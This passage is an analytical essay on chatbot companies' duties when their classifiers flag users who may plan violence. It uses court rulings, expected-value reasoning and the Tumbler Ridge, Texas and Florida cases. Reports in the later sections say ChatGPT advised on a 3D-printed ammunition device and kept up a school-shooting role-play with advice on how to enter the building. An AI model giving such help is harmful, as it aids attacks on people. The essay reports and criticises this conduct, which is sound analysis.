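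| Response | User is planning an attack | User is harmless | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close the file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask whether the user is all right | 100 | −1 | about 25 |
| Refer the user to the police | 1,000 | −5,000 | −3,440 |

Asking is the best response given the company's evidence, and it would remain so until the probability that the user is planning an attack reached about 85%. If the company knew what he was doing, asking would never be best, because it should call the police if he is planning an attack and leave him alone if he is a novelist.

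If the loss from a mistaken referral were only 50, though, referring would be better than asking the question once the probability passed about 5%. So Jackson's case supports choosing based on the evidence rather than caution in general. Choosing this way sometimes means taking a step that the company would reject if it knew everything.

### How courts have framed the duty

Several courts have developed versions of this idea, mostly for states. In 1988, a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had received enough warning to prevent it. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the judges held that a state must do all that could reasonably be expected of it to avoid a real and immediate risk to life that it knew about or ought to have known about. A state breaches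 this duty only if three things are true:

1. The authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's criminal acts.
2. They failed to take measures within the scope of their powers.
3. Those measures, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid the risk.

The test separates the same questions as the reconstructed argument. The duty arises only if the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger, so a claim that someone is in danger does not trigger it by itself. The authorities can be expected to act only within their powers, and the third condition does not specify which measure they should take. The judges also insisted that police respect a suspect's rights. The Osmans lost their right-to-life claim because the judges were not satisfied that the police knew or ought to have known of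 such a risk.

The same court later set out what "ought to have known" requires, in a case from Austria. In May 2012, Senay Kurt told police that her husband had choked and raped her three days earlier, and that since March he had been threatening every day to kill her and to kill their children in front of her. He had already been convicted of injuring her. The police questioned the family, photographed her injuries and found no gun registered in his name. They took his keys and barred him from the family home and her parents' home for two weeks, but nobody told the children's school. Three days after her report, her husband went to the school, told a teacher he wanted to give his son some money, and fatally shot the boy in the basement.

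In the European Court of Human Rights' *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), all seventeen judges agreed that authorities must respond immediately to an allegation of domestic violence and carry out a risk assessment that is "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive". To be autonomous and proactive, officers must ask their own questions and collect information from other agencies, because a frightened victim may play down the danger or leave things out. A comprehensive assessment covers the known risk factors and everyone who might be in danger. The judges also wanted authorities to keep a basic record of the assessment.

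The judges reasoned that authorities need a risk assessment to be able to tell whether a life is at risk, so the duty to assess comes before the knowledge. The duty concerns the steps authorities take rather than the outcome, so the boy's death did not in itself put Austria in breach.

The judges then split ten to seven on whether the police had done enough. The majority found no violation because they thought the threats were aimed at the mother, the order covered the places where the children had been in danger, and nothing suggested an attack at school. The seven dissenters pointed out that the father had threatened the children's lives, that nobody had separately assessed the risk that he would kill them, and that the police never asked his wife whether he had a gun. They also thought that an order limited to certain places could not contain the danger, since it came from the father himself.

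The dissenters have the stronger argument about inquiry, since asking about guns and phoning the school would have taken almost no effort. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Kurt v Austria* comment goes further, claiming there is little doubt that a better assessment and a warning to the school would have prevented the killing. That is too confident, because the father could still have waited at the gate. In a concurring opinion, eight of the majority judges warned against this kind of hindsight and added that a protective measure can provoke the person it restrains.

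*Kurt* is also relevant to the question of authority. European human rights law allows preventive detention only within narrow limits, and the majority saw no reason to question the Austrian decision not to detain the father. But it held that authorities who cannot lawfully detain someone must still take less intrusive measures that address the risk. Similarly, a company that lacks grounds for a police referral must still consider what else it could do.

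The International Court of Justice applied a related duty to states in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, starting when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The more a state can influence the people likely to commit genocide, the more it must do. Its influence depends on its distance from the events and its political and other links with those people. Serbia had close links with the Bosnian Serb forces that killed more than 7,000 people at Srebrenica in 1995. The court found that Serbia had not committed genocide itself but had breached its duty to prevent it.

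Capacity to influence is a useful idea for the school case because the company can close the user's account and stop its chatbot from helping him, while a rival that happens to hear about the message can do neither. The International Court of Justice also held that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, since the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. That rule suits genocide better than a doubtful message, because when a referral is unlikely to prevent anything and could badly hurt the user, the low chance of success is a fair reason to choose another response.

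The narrowest version of this responsibility comes from American law. In 2009, a 25-year-old graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) killed himself minutes after a professor phoned to criticise an email he had sent. He had attempted suicide twice before enrolling. He had declined the university's help, was seeing other clinicians, and wanted MIT to keep his mental health separate from his academic problems. His family sued, and in *Nguyen v. MIT*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2018) ruled that MIT had owed him no duty to prevent his suicide.

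The judges held that a university has such a duty only if it actually knows that a student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before enrolling, or has stated a plan or intention to do so. General remarks about suicidal thoughts are not enough, partly because so many students have them. The judges cited a survey of more than 63,000 students in which 10.3% had seriously considered suicide in the past year and 1.5% had attempted it. A duty based on such thoughts alone could cover about seven times as many students as attempted suicide.

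When the duty does arise, the university must follow its suicide prevention protocol. If it has no protocol, the employee who learns of the danger must contact officials who can help the student get clinical care, or notify the student's emergency contact if the student refuses care. In an emergency, employees must call emergency services. The duty lasts only as long as the danger, so it can end when clinicians conclude that the student is no longer at risk.

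To justify this, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court drew on a formula by the American judge Learned Hand, under which liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. This resembles the action threshold, but the burden in Hand's formula usually falls on whoever takes the precaution. The harm that a mistaken intervention does to a student has to be considered separately, and the judges did so by stressing that students are adults with a right to privacy.

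Under *Kurt*, Austrian police must ask victims about things they have not thought to mention, but under *Nguyen*, a professor in Massachusetts need not probe for suicidal intentions that a student has not expressed. *Nguyen* therefore counts against the idea that everyone who notices a warning sign has a legal duty to investigate it. The most plausible explanation for the difference is that police have the job, training and powers to investigate, and professors do not. A professor who hears a student talk about wanting to die should surely still ask how he is, but the moral duty may extend no further than asking and suggesting where to get help.

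Like the police, a company's reviewers have the job of assessing danger, but they may have no more clinical training than a professor.

### One message, slow facts and urgent facts

The reasoning of these courts suggests seven steps for handling the school message, though none of them wrote instructions for a chat company. The same steps can lead to different results, as two versions of the facts show. In both, the user has written that he is thinking about taking a gun to his old school. In the slow version, he names no school or date and has spent several weeks describing how other pupils bullied him there. In the urgent version, it is 7.40 on Monday morning, and he has just added that he is parked outside North School with the gun, waiting for the doors to unlock at eight.

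| Step | Slow facts | Urgent facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve the signal | Save the conversation and restrict who can open it | Software saves it automatically |
| Check it | Read the message, then the surrounding conversation; look for innocent explanations | Read the last few messages for any clear sign of fiction |
| Judge severity and imminence | Very grave if real; no sign of a date, target or weapon | Very grave, and perhaps 20 minutes away |
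| Find who has authority | The safety manager decides on referrals; a clinician can advise | The police can reach him; the school can keep its doors locked |
| Choose the least harmful adequate response | Ask how he is, offer a crisis line, refuse any help with an attack | Call the police and the school |
| Record reasons | Write them down before closing the file, with what would change the decision | Write them down after the calls |
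| Review | Look again the next day and after any new flag | Pass on new facts at once; later, find out how long the flag waited |

The company should first save the conversation in which it detected a risk, because nobody can check it once it is deleted. But a permanent archive of people's worst thoughts would itself be dangerous, so the company should also decide when to delete what it has saved.

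The "least harmful adequate" response is the one that does the least harm while still addressing the risk. Asking the user a question does less harm than calling the police, but on Monday morning it is not adequate, because he could walk into the school while the chatbot waits for an answer. In the slower version of the case, there is time to try something milder, and a call might frighten or humiliate someone who was finally talking about being bullied.

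The reviewer should write down what she does not know as well as what she found. "No date mentioned" means little if she read only one message. Reviewing the decision again matters most when facts emerge slowly. If the user asks about North School's doors on Wednesday, the reasons for the previous Friday's decision to wait no longer hold. Review also protects the user after a referral. If the company learns that he was quoting a film script, it should tell the police quickly.

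An organisation can settle much of this before any message arrives. Shen, Silverman and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethics Checklist for Digital Health Research in Psychiatry*, set out 20 questions for researchers who collect data such as text messages, location and heart rate from psychiatric patients. Four concern danger: whether everyone in the lab knows when to flag a result for a supervisor, at what point the team would intervene to protect someone, whether its suicide procedure suits the new kinds of data, and how it would handle legally required reports. In keeping with the procedural claim, Shen and colleagues leave the answers to researchers but want them to make their choices explicit and give reasons for them.

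### Procedure as an excuse for doing nothing

The most serious objection is that a company could follow all seven steps and protect nobody. Joshua DeShaney's caseworker kept a detailed record of his injuries while his father went on beating him. Institutions like procedures partly because their lawyers can cite them in the institution's defense, and a long record can make a negligent institution look careful.

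Following a procedure is sometimes enough to meet a legal duty. Holland & Knight (2023), an American law firm, describes one of the few rulings to apply *Nguyen*. A state trial court found that Harvard University and two administrators had met their duty to a student who later killed himself, because they had used emergency protocols and arranged for clinical care. Harvard had also made him sign a "care contract" to stay enrolled, but the court held that this did not commit the university to continuing care. The ruling may have been fair to the administrators, who weren't clinicians, but it also means an institution can meet its legal duty quite early in a crisis that lasts for months.

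Shen and colleagues say that research should not proceed until a team can answer "Yes" or "Pending" to every question on their checklist. Read literally, this would let a team start collecting patients' messages while its procedure for handling suicide risk was still "Pending".

A defender can reply that the assessment must be real. The eight concurring judges in *Kurt* made this point about standardised questionnaires, which may prove little if officials treat them as a bureaucratic routine. An outsider can partly check for this. If the company has closed its last 1,000 flags without acting, and its own figures predict about nine planners among them, it should explain why it did nothing.

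The defender must also concede that a procedural responsibility would be worthless if it covered only how a company assesses a risk and not how it responds. The European Court of Human Rights examines both the quality of the authorities' assessment and the measures they took. "Decide for reasons" must likewise mean that the reasons are good enough and the response fits them. The procedural claim then includes some of the protection claim, because a company that finds a real plan must do something likely to help. The two claims still differ in what they require before the company has found anything.

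### When there is no time

Emergencies seem to leave no time for assessment. A reviewer who opens the urgent message at 7.40 should pick up the phone, and any theory that requires her to fill in a form first must be wrong.

How long she should spend checking depends on how much harm the delay might do. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the man outside the school is telling the truth. Calling the police would do 1,000 units of good if he is and 500 units of harm if he isn't. Ten more minutes of reading would settle the question. Waiting would prevent an average of 0.4 × 500 = 200 units of harm from a mistaken call. But if he acts before she calls, the benefit of calling is lost. If d is the chance that he would act during those ten minutes, waiting loses an average of d × 0.6 × 1,000 = 600d units of good. She should keep reading only if 600d is less than 200, that is, if d is below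 one in three.

In the slow case, the chance d that he will attack in the next ten minutes is close to zero, so reading on is clearly worthwhile. If the doors are about to open, d could well be above one in three. The figures also hold only if ten minutes of reading would remove all doubt. If it would leave her almost as unsure as before, she should call even sooner.

The call at 7.41 does not bypass the procedural responsibility, because in about a minute she has looked at the message, judged the risk to be grave and imminent, and chosen people who can intervene. She must still give her reasons in writing afterwards.

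A stronger version of this objection is that frightened people judge badly when they have only a minute, and a reviewer might freeze or try to reach her manager. A fixed instruction, such as "if a user says he is at the target with a weapon, call the emergency services", would probably work better than her judgement. This is true, and the company should give its reviewers such instructions. It can assess that kind of case in advance, with time to consult the police and schools, and answer for the rule it adopts. But a reviewer who follows the rule then has a definite duty, triggered by specific facts that someone has read, which are much more than a flag.

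### When the assessment leaves one option

In the urgent case, a competent assessment ends with a duty to call the police. If that happens often, opponents may also argue that detection does create a duty to intervene, and that the procedural claim only delays it by a few minutes or days.

The first half of this is correct. The reconstructed argument is compatible with specific duties at the end of an assessment, and a defender who denied them would have to say that the reviewer may choose whether to call at 7.41. In *Nguyen*, the judges moved from an open duty to a specific one in the same way. A university must generally take "reasonable measures", but the judges thought it obvious that in an emergency these include contacting the police, fire service or medical personnel.

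The second half is wrong because the assessment affects whether a report should be made, not only when. Most flagged users are harmless, so most assessments should end without a report. Detection therefore doesn't create a duty to report, since only a few flags eventually lead to one. Even when an assessment finds real danger, there may be a choice of responses. In *Kurt*, the judges described a "toolbox" of measures from which authorities should choose one adequate to the risk, and the authorities could have warned the school without detaining the father.

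But the objection exposes an ambiguity. Suppose the plan is real and any careful reviewer would have seen it, but nobody opened the file. It would be odd to say that the company had only a duty to read it. The company also had a duty to warn the school, which it failed to fulfil because nobody read the file. The legal doctrine of constructive knowledge gives the same result. The dissenting judges in *Kurt* wrote that authorities may claim ignorance of a risk only on the basis of a proper assessment, and by that standard a company that skipped the assessment cannot claim ignorance.

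### Whether this is only reasonable care

A lawyer might object that a "procedural responsibility" is just a new name for the old standard of reasonable care. The *Tarasoff* majority asked therapists to use reasonable care and left the particular steps open. *Osman* requires what could reasonably be expected, and *Nguyen* requires reasonable measures. Careful people preserve evidence, check it and think before they act, so the existing standard may already cover these steps.

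This is mostly right about what the company must do once it has a duty. The seven steps describe what reasonable care would involve for someone with an uncertain signal, and a court could arrive at each of them without the new term.

Negligence law and the procedural claim differ over when someone is at fault. As the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained, a person who sues for negligence must prove a duty of care, a breach of it, damage, and a causal link between the breach and the damage. If the company deletes its queue unread and by luck no one attacks a school, nobody has suffered the damage needed to sue. Under the procedural claim, the company is still at fault because it risked other people's lives without checking how great the risk was.

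A company could also say that it has no special relationship with the pupils and therefore owes them no care. Under the procedural claim, this fails as a moral defence, because the duty to look arises when the possible harm is grave, reading the signal takes little effort and nobody else can read it. Someone who thinks strangers owe each other nothing, even morally, will reject that claim, and the appeal to reasonable care would not persuade them either.

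The company also has to answer to the user, so a reasoned decision has to consider what a referral would do to him. Discussions of a duty to protect tend to concentrate on the potential victim, and a company that cared only about the pupils could refer everyone. Reasonable care could cover the user too, since a careless report can injure someone, but he is easier to forget when the question is only whether the company did enough to stop an attack.

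Many state chatbot laws already go beyond ordinary negligence in one of these ways. They require a protocol for conversations about suicide, and an operator without one breaks the law even if no user is harmed.

### What counts as a breach

Because the responsibility is to take appropriate steps, not to guarantee an outcome, whether an attack follows does not prove whether a company breached it. The table applies this standard to five companies that receive the same flag.

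| What the company did | What a careful reading would have shown | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left the flag unread | A plan to attack a named school | Attack | Breach: failed to assess and failed to protect |
| Left the flag unread | A thriller | Nothing | Breach: failed to assess |
| Read it carefully and closed the file with reasons | Nothing to distinguish it from a thriller | Attack | No breach |
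| Read it, recognised a plan and only filed a note | A plan to attack a named school | User changed his mind | Breach: inadequate response |
| Sent every flag to the police unread | A thriller | Officers searched the user's home | Breach: failed to assess and harmed the user |

The third company will find its decision hard to defend in public. The victims' parents will ask why someone read the message and did nothing, and the company's written reasons will look foolish beside the news reports. But those reasons still distinguish it from the first company, because without them an outsider could not tell whether the reviewer weighed the innocent explanations or was just trying to finish her shift.

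The second company is the most likely to escape notice, because nobody was hurt and the user never learned that his chapter had triggered a flag. The company is slightly at fault if it missed one flag by accident, but much more so if it never reads any, because sooner or later a flag will concern a real plan.

A company may also be at fault before a reviewer opens any file. If she has no way to reach someone with authority to make a referral, or if her employer rewards her for closing files quickly, the people who designed her job are mainly responsible for the breach. She shares responsibility if she stops reading properly, but she can't fix a broken referral process herself.

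Capacity is harder to judge. At ten minutes each, 1,009 flags would take one person about 168 hours to read, or a little over four weeks of full-time work. If that many arrived every week, the company would need five reviewers. A large firm can afford them, but a volunteer group running a small chat service may not. In *Osman* and *Kurt*, the European Court of Human Rights refused to impose an impossible or disproportionate burden even on states.

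The small service could raise the classifier's threshold so that it flags fewer people, or review the highest-scoring cases first. Either way, some real plans will probably go unread. That is defensible if the service has estimated how many it will miss and cannot reasonably find more help. It is much less defensible if the service set the threshold to match the number of reviewers it wanted to pay for.

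## Tumbler Ridge and the police referrals that followed

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. Employees read her conversations and the company closed the account, but it did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself.

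### From the flag to the apology

Sixteen days after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. O'Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers considered both whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral, in what it could see at the time.

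Mint, relaying a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, says that Van Rootselaar had described gun violence over several days, and that some employees took this as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the people suing OpenAI say two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. They also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendation. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this.

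OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who opened new accounts, but it missed Van Rootselaar. The company discovered her second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

In her letter, O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and direct contacts with Canadian police. She also described looser criteria for referrals: OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and now accepted that a user might be dangerous without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to police if it found the account today. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called this "cold comfort" and said companies could not be trusted to set their own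 thresholds.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police. OpenAI's lawyers have since argued that the company had no duty to alert them. These positions are compatible, since a company can regret a decision, or accept that it was morally wrong, while denying that it broke the law. But they make it hard to know whether OpenAI thinks it made a mistake in June 2025 or only thinks its rules were too strict.

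### The lawsuits

The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge MP backs mother’s lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter was shot three times by Van Rootselaar, sued OpenAI in March. More families sued in April, and another 30 lawsuits followed at the start of September. Eby blamed the September suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation.

British Columbia filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, which carries a Canadian Press report. The province and the local school district accuse OpenAI of negligence, of aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and of selling a defective product. The province also wants the cost of a new school. Some accounts date the suit to July, and the title of a lawyer's blog post, kylaleelawyer's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI.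 Winning Is the Hard Part*, suggests it had already begun. But in July the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced only that it had retained law firms to explore its options. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in a Government of British Columbia statement on 2 September that it was still exploring them.

On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss the suits, which numbered 41 by 20 November. According to Infobae, they argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. Mark Stacey, whose wife was among the dead, had argued in October that OpenAI owed a duty to protect third parties. OpenAI replied that this duty doesn't apply because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

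The first dispute is over where to hold the trial. OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia, where the witnesses are. The province argues that they belong in California because the chat logs and OpenAI's review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing on this for 17 December. As of 20 November, she had not decided whether OpenAI owed the victims anything. British Columbia has elected a new government, and Sharma has urged it to continue the province's suit.

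### What the conversations showed

In June 2025 the company had a classifier's score, and people had also read the conversations. The reports describe several days of writing about gun violence but do not mention a named school or a date from that time.

Later reports are more alarming. HeadTopics' *BC Attorney General Condemns ChatGPT Role in Tumbler Ridge Tragedy*, an aggregator's account of reporting by Mother Jones and others, says that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer, advised her on improving it, and described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom. If these exchanges took place on the second account after the ban, the June reviewers could not have read them and cannot fairly be judged by them. The exchanges would still count against OpenAI's detection system, which should have caught either the new account or what she wrote there.

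OpenAI's lawyers point out that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. OpenAI closed her first account in June, so these figures must include at least some use of her second. Since no message mentioned the school, there is good reason to doubt that a reviewer could have predicted this attack. The drop in messages is a much weaker reason, because someone who has finished planning may have less to ask.

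Outsiders can't yet check any of this. OpenAI wants the full history sealed, arguing that releasing it could affect the police investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts.

### Who knew what

The employees who wanted a referral apparently believed that Van Rootselaar might attack someone, but they had no authority to call the police on OpenAI's behalf. The leaders who had that authority may have known the case only through a summary. If the plaintiffs are right that the global affairs team overruled the reviewers, people responsible for the company's political relations made a judgement about danger. That would be a serious flaw even if their decision was reasonable.

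Organisations other than OpenAI might also have had relevant information. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI mentions police officers, mental health providers and school officials in British Columbia in its motion, and predicts an overlap with Canada's examination of its own institutions. The company evidently expects to argue about what local agencies knew and did.

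This may help OpenAI in court, since the failures of others bear on what caused the deaths. It could also strengthen the moral case for calling the police. Only a call would have let an officer who already had some concern about Van Rootselaar combine it with OpenAI's report, just as an agency can combine a teacher's suspicion with a doctor's.

### What OpenAI was allowed to do

American law probably did not prevent OpenAI from referring the case to police. Even if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, it allows disclosure in emergencies. OpenAI could have argued that a danger with no specific date was not yet an emergency, but several employees reportedly thought the danger justified calling the police.

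The company's record also suggests that it felt free to make referrals. Mint reports that the company typically made about 15 to 30 a year. In one case, it contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting.

Its practical arrangements for Canada were poorer. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police only after ministers asked for them. The lack of direct contacts might explain a slow referral, but not why there was none, since anyone can telephone the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

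No statute required OpenAI to make that call. Global News notes that Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour, and American law generally leaves such disclosures to the provider's discretion. Courts could still find a duty under negligence law, although OpenAI's relationship with its users is unlike a therapist's with patients. The evidence for a moral duty is stronger than the legal position suggests.

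### The case that OpenAI had to report

Anyone defending a duty to report can concede that an automated flag alone does not create one. By the time OpenAI decided whether to report, people had read the conversations, and at least some of them thought the danger was real. The possible harm was mass murder. Nobody outside the company had seen what Van Rootselaar wrote, so no one else could report it.

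The requirement of imminent planning is also hard to defend. People who plan attacks have no reason to tell a chatbot the date, and the police can do more with a warning months before an attack than with one that morning. An early report also leaves time for milder measures, such as a visit from someone trained in mental health or a check on the guns in the house. OpenAI gave up the strict version of this requirement, which suggests that it came to see the problem.

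The company thought the conversations were serious enough to ban her account. A banned user learns that somebody is worried, but the ban protects nobody if she opens another account or stops writing about her plans.

OpenAI's best answer is that the same reasoning would apply to a great many harmless users. *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (The Standard, 2026) reports that lawyers for the families allege OpenAI kept silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". The lawyers present this as a damning motive, but if thousands of conversations really did look like the shooter's, that is also evidence that hers were a weak signal.

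But OpenAI could have reported only the accounts that reviewers recommended referring, rather than nobody or thousands of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software rated 2,000 accounts as high-risk as hers, that one belonged to a future attacker, and that reviewers recommended referring 40, including that one. Suppose also that referring the attacker does 10,000 units of good and each mistaken referral does 50 units of harm. Referring all 2,000 would then cause about 90,000 units of net harm, while referring the 40 would produce about 8,000 units of net good. With the lower value of 1,000 for referring the attacker, even the 40 referrals would do slightly more harm than good.

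Whether OpenAI should have had a policy of following its reviewers' recommendations therefore depends on how often those recommendations were sound. OpenAI has the records to estimate this, or at least to count the recommendations, but hasn't published them. Its worry about false alarms was reasonable. Mint reports that the company feared police arriving unannounced would distress a young person and their family. But 40 extra referrals would be a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

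Eby said the deaths could have been prevented, and the province's lawyers wrote in their complaint that one call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but officers might also have visited in June 2025, found nothing to justify action and left. Any duty to report depended on what a call was likely to achieve then, not on proof that it would have worked.

### Whether a ban was enough

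OpenAI says it followed its process, in which software flagged the account, people reviewed it and applied a threshold, and the company acted on the result. This is far better than leaving the flag unread, but there are three reasons to think the process was inadequate even if OpenAI followed it correctly.

First, the ban was an inadequate response to the danger. It stopped ChatGPT from helping Van Rootselaar through that account, which was worth doing, but it did less for the people around her. If OpenAI thought a police referral premature, it could have pointed her to a crisis service, asked an outside expert for a second opinion or set a date to review the case. O'Leary's letter mentions none of these steps for the June account. The families' lawyers also claim that OpenAI tells banned users how to resume using the service, including how to get round a 30-day suspension, which would mean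 the ban achieved very little.

O'Leary wrote on 26 February that OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes took effect and reported no answer. If they took effect before the shooting, OpenAI already had rules under which it would have referred Van Rootselaar to police. O'Leary did not say that OpenAI had reviewed the accounts it banned under the old rules. Reviewing all of them might have been too much work, but OpenAI could have reviewed just the cases in which reviewers had recommended a referral, which would have been a short list.

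OpenAI has also been slow to explain its decision. It met the ministers, disclosed the second account and apologised. But the province says the company refused to hand over the chats, and The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes a similar dispute with British Columbia's privacy commissioner. The commissioner's office asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce documents. By 30 October, OpenAI had asked a court to review the order. A company may challenge an order it thinks unlawful, and OpenAI has some reason to protect a police investigation, but eight months later the people affected still could not see how it had reached its decision.

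The public record therefore suggests that OpenAI met the duty to assess but probably fell short in its response and its review. This judgement would be the same if Van Rootselaar had never hurt anyone. New evidence could change it. For example, the review records might show that the leaders had careful reasons for overruling the employees, or that nobody with relevant expertise ever looked at the case.

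### Texas and Florida

Another OpenAI case shows how much the outcome affects our view of these decisions. According to Mint, a Texas teenager asked ChatGPT after school to role-play a scenario in which he shot his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of his school, and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours and gave advice on where to enter the building and what to say when the police came. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities. The employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since.

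On the reported facts, the evidence against him was stronger than the evidence against Van Rootselaar in June 2025. He had chosen a particular school and victims, and he apparently had a gun. The main evidence that he was not a threat was that he called it a fantasy, which a real attacker could also do. If the decision about Van Rootselaar was wrong, the decision about him was probably worse, and only luck or his own restraint prevented an attack. OpenAI had another reason to act, because its own product had given him advice he could use.

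Mint reports that staff debated this case at a meeting in the summer of 2025, where they used about ten cases to work out when to make referrals. The investigations team wanted many more referrals, while the legal team argued for more privacy. Such a meeting is a good idea because it lets a company settle its standards before the next emergency, but only if the people present are willing to change a standard that leads to the wrong decision in a case they are discussing.

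In Florida, Anthropic did report a user. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes a woman who wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Investigators say the next day she mentioned a new gun. After Anthropic's reviewers reported her, officers detained her at home without incident. Court records list a felony charge of making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism. She said the conversation was a diary.

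She had named a target and, allegedly, a weapon, so a reviewer had good reason to think the danger was serious and imminent. The referral seems easier to justify than most. But her arrest doesn't show whether she would have attacked anyone, and the felony charge is for what she wrote. The law covers threats sent in any manner in which another person may view them. If prosecutors argue that Anthropic's reviewer was that other person, the review that uncovered the threat would also help make it a crime.

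Some referrals have had less serious consequences. In August, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a Claude conversation and said he had bought a rifle. Anthropic told the San Francisco police, who did not arrest the user. OpenAI reported Darren Zhou to the FBI after he wrote about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill and received eight years' probation.

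These cases do not show how accurate referrals are in general, because journalists are most likely to hear of the ones that end in an arrest. Anthropic's report on government requests does not count the referrals the company makes on its own initiative. The figure of 15 to 30 referrals a year for OpenAI comes from a press investigation. Without fuller numbers, outsiders cannot tell how many harmless people the companies report for each dangerous one.

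The lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas alleges a different failure, in which 38 flags led to no restriction. If nobody at Google read those flags, the company never reached the decision that OpenAI faced in June 2025.

| Case | What the company reportedly had | What it did | Known result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van Rootselaar, June 2025 | Several days of writing about gun violence | Human review and a ban | Eight people killed in February 2026 |
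| Texas teenager | Role-play, pictures with a gun, a school map, photographs of victims | Discussed the case, made no referral | No known violence |
| Florida woman, September 2026 | A named target, then a mention of a new gun | Human review and a police referral | Arrest and a felony charge |
| Gavalas, 2025 | 38 flags, according to the lawsuit | No restriction, according to the lawsuit | He killed himself |

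The last column is a poor guide to how good the decisions were. Judged by that column, the Texas decision looks better than the one about Van Rootselaar, even though OpenAI seems to have had more reason to act in Texas.

### Why companies treat self-harm differently

Gavalas's case also raises the question of whom Google should have told. OpenAI's safety notice limits police referrals to cases where other people are at risk, but no company says whether such a notice overrides its broader policies. Cheon and colleagues distinguish a referral to the authorities from an alert to a parent, a crisis service or a contact the user has chosen. An alert mainly leads to care, while a referral can turn the conversation into evidence.

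One reason to prefer alerts for self-harm is that a police visit can make things worse. Cheon and colleagues cite Marks (2019), who warns that software for detecting suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary hospital stays. Users can suffer these harms even when the software correctly detects a risk.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a police visit does 300 units of good if a user is in danger and 100 units of harm if not, while contact from a crisis worker does 200 units of good or 2 of harm. The police visit is worth making only if the chance of danger is above 25%, while the crisis worker's contact is worthwhile above about 1%. The visit is the better choice only above about 50%. A threat to a school is different, because a crisis worker can help the user but can't lock the school's doors or take away a gun.

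Consent also matters. A suicidal adult can often accept help, refuse it or decide beforehand whom a company should contact. The pupils at a school cannot consent to the risk that a stranger's threat is serious, because they don't know about the threat.

Telling the police about a suicidal user can still be justified. If someone has taken an overdose and won't give an address, emergency services may be the only ones who can find them in time. But an alert can also do harm, for instance by revealing to a violent father what his daughter has said about him.

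The hardest cases involve a risk of both suicide and violence against others. Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself, and a person who expects to die may care little about being caught. A company could miss a threat to others if it sends every mention of suicide to a helpline, and could frighten off someone who mostly wanted to die if it sends every violent remark to the police. Reviewers therefore have to look for both risks. If there is good evidence of a plan to kill other people, the report to the police should mention the user's despair so that the officers who respond know the person's state of mind.
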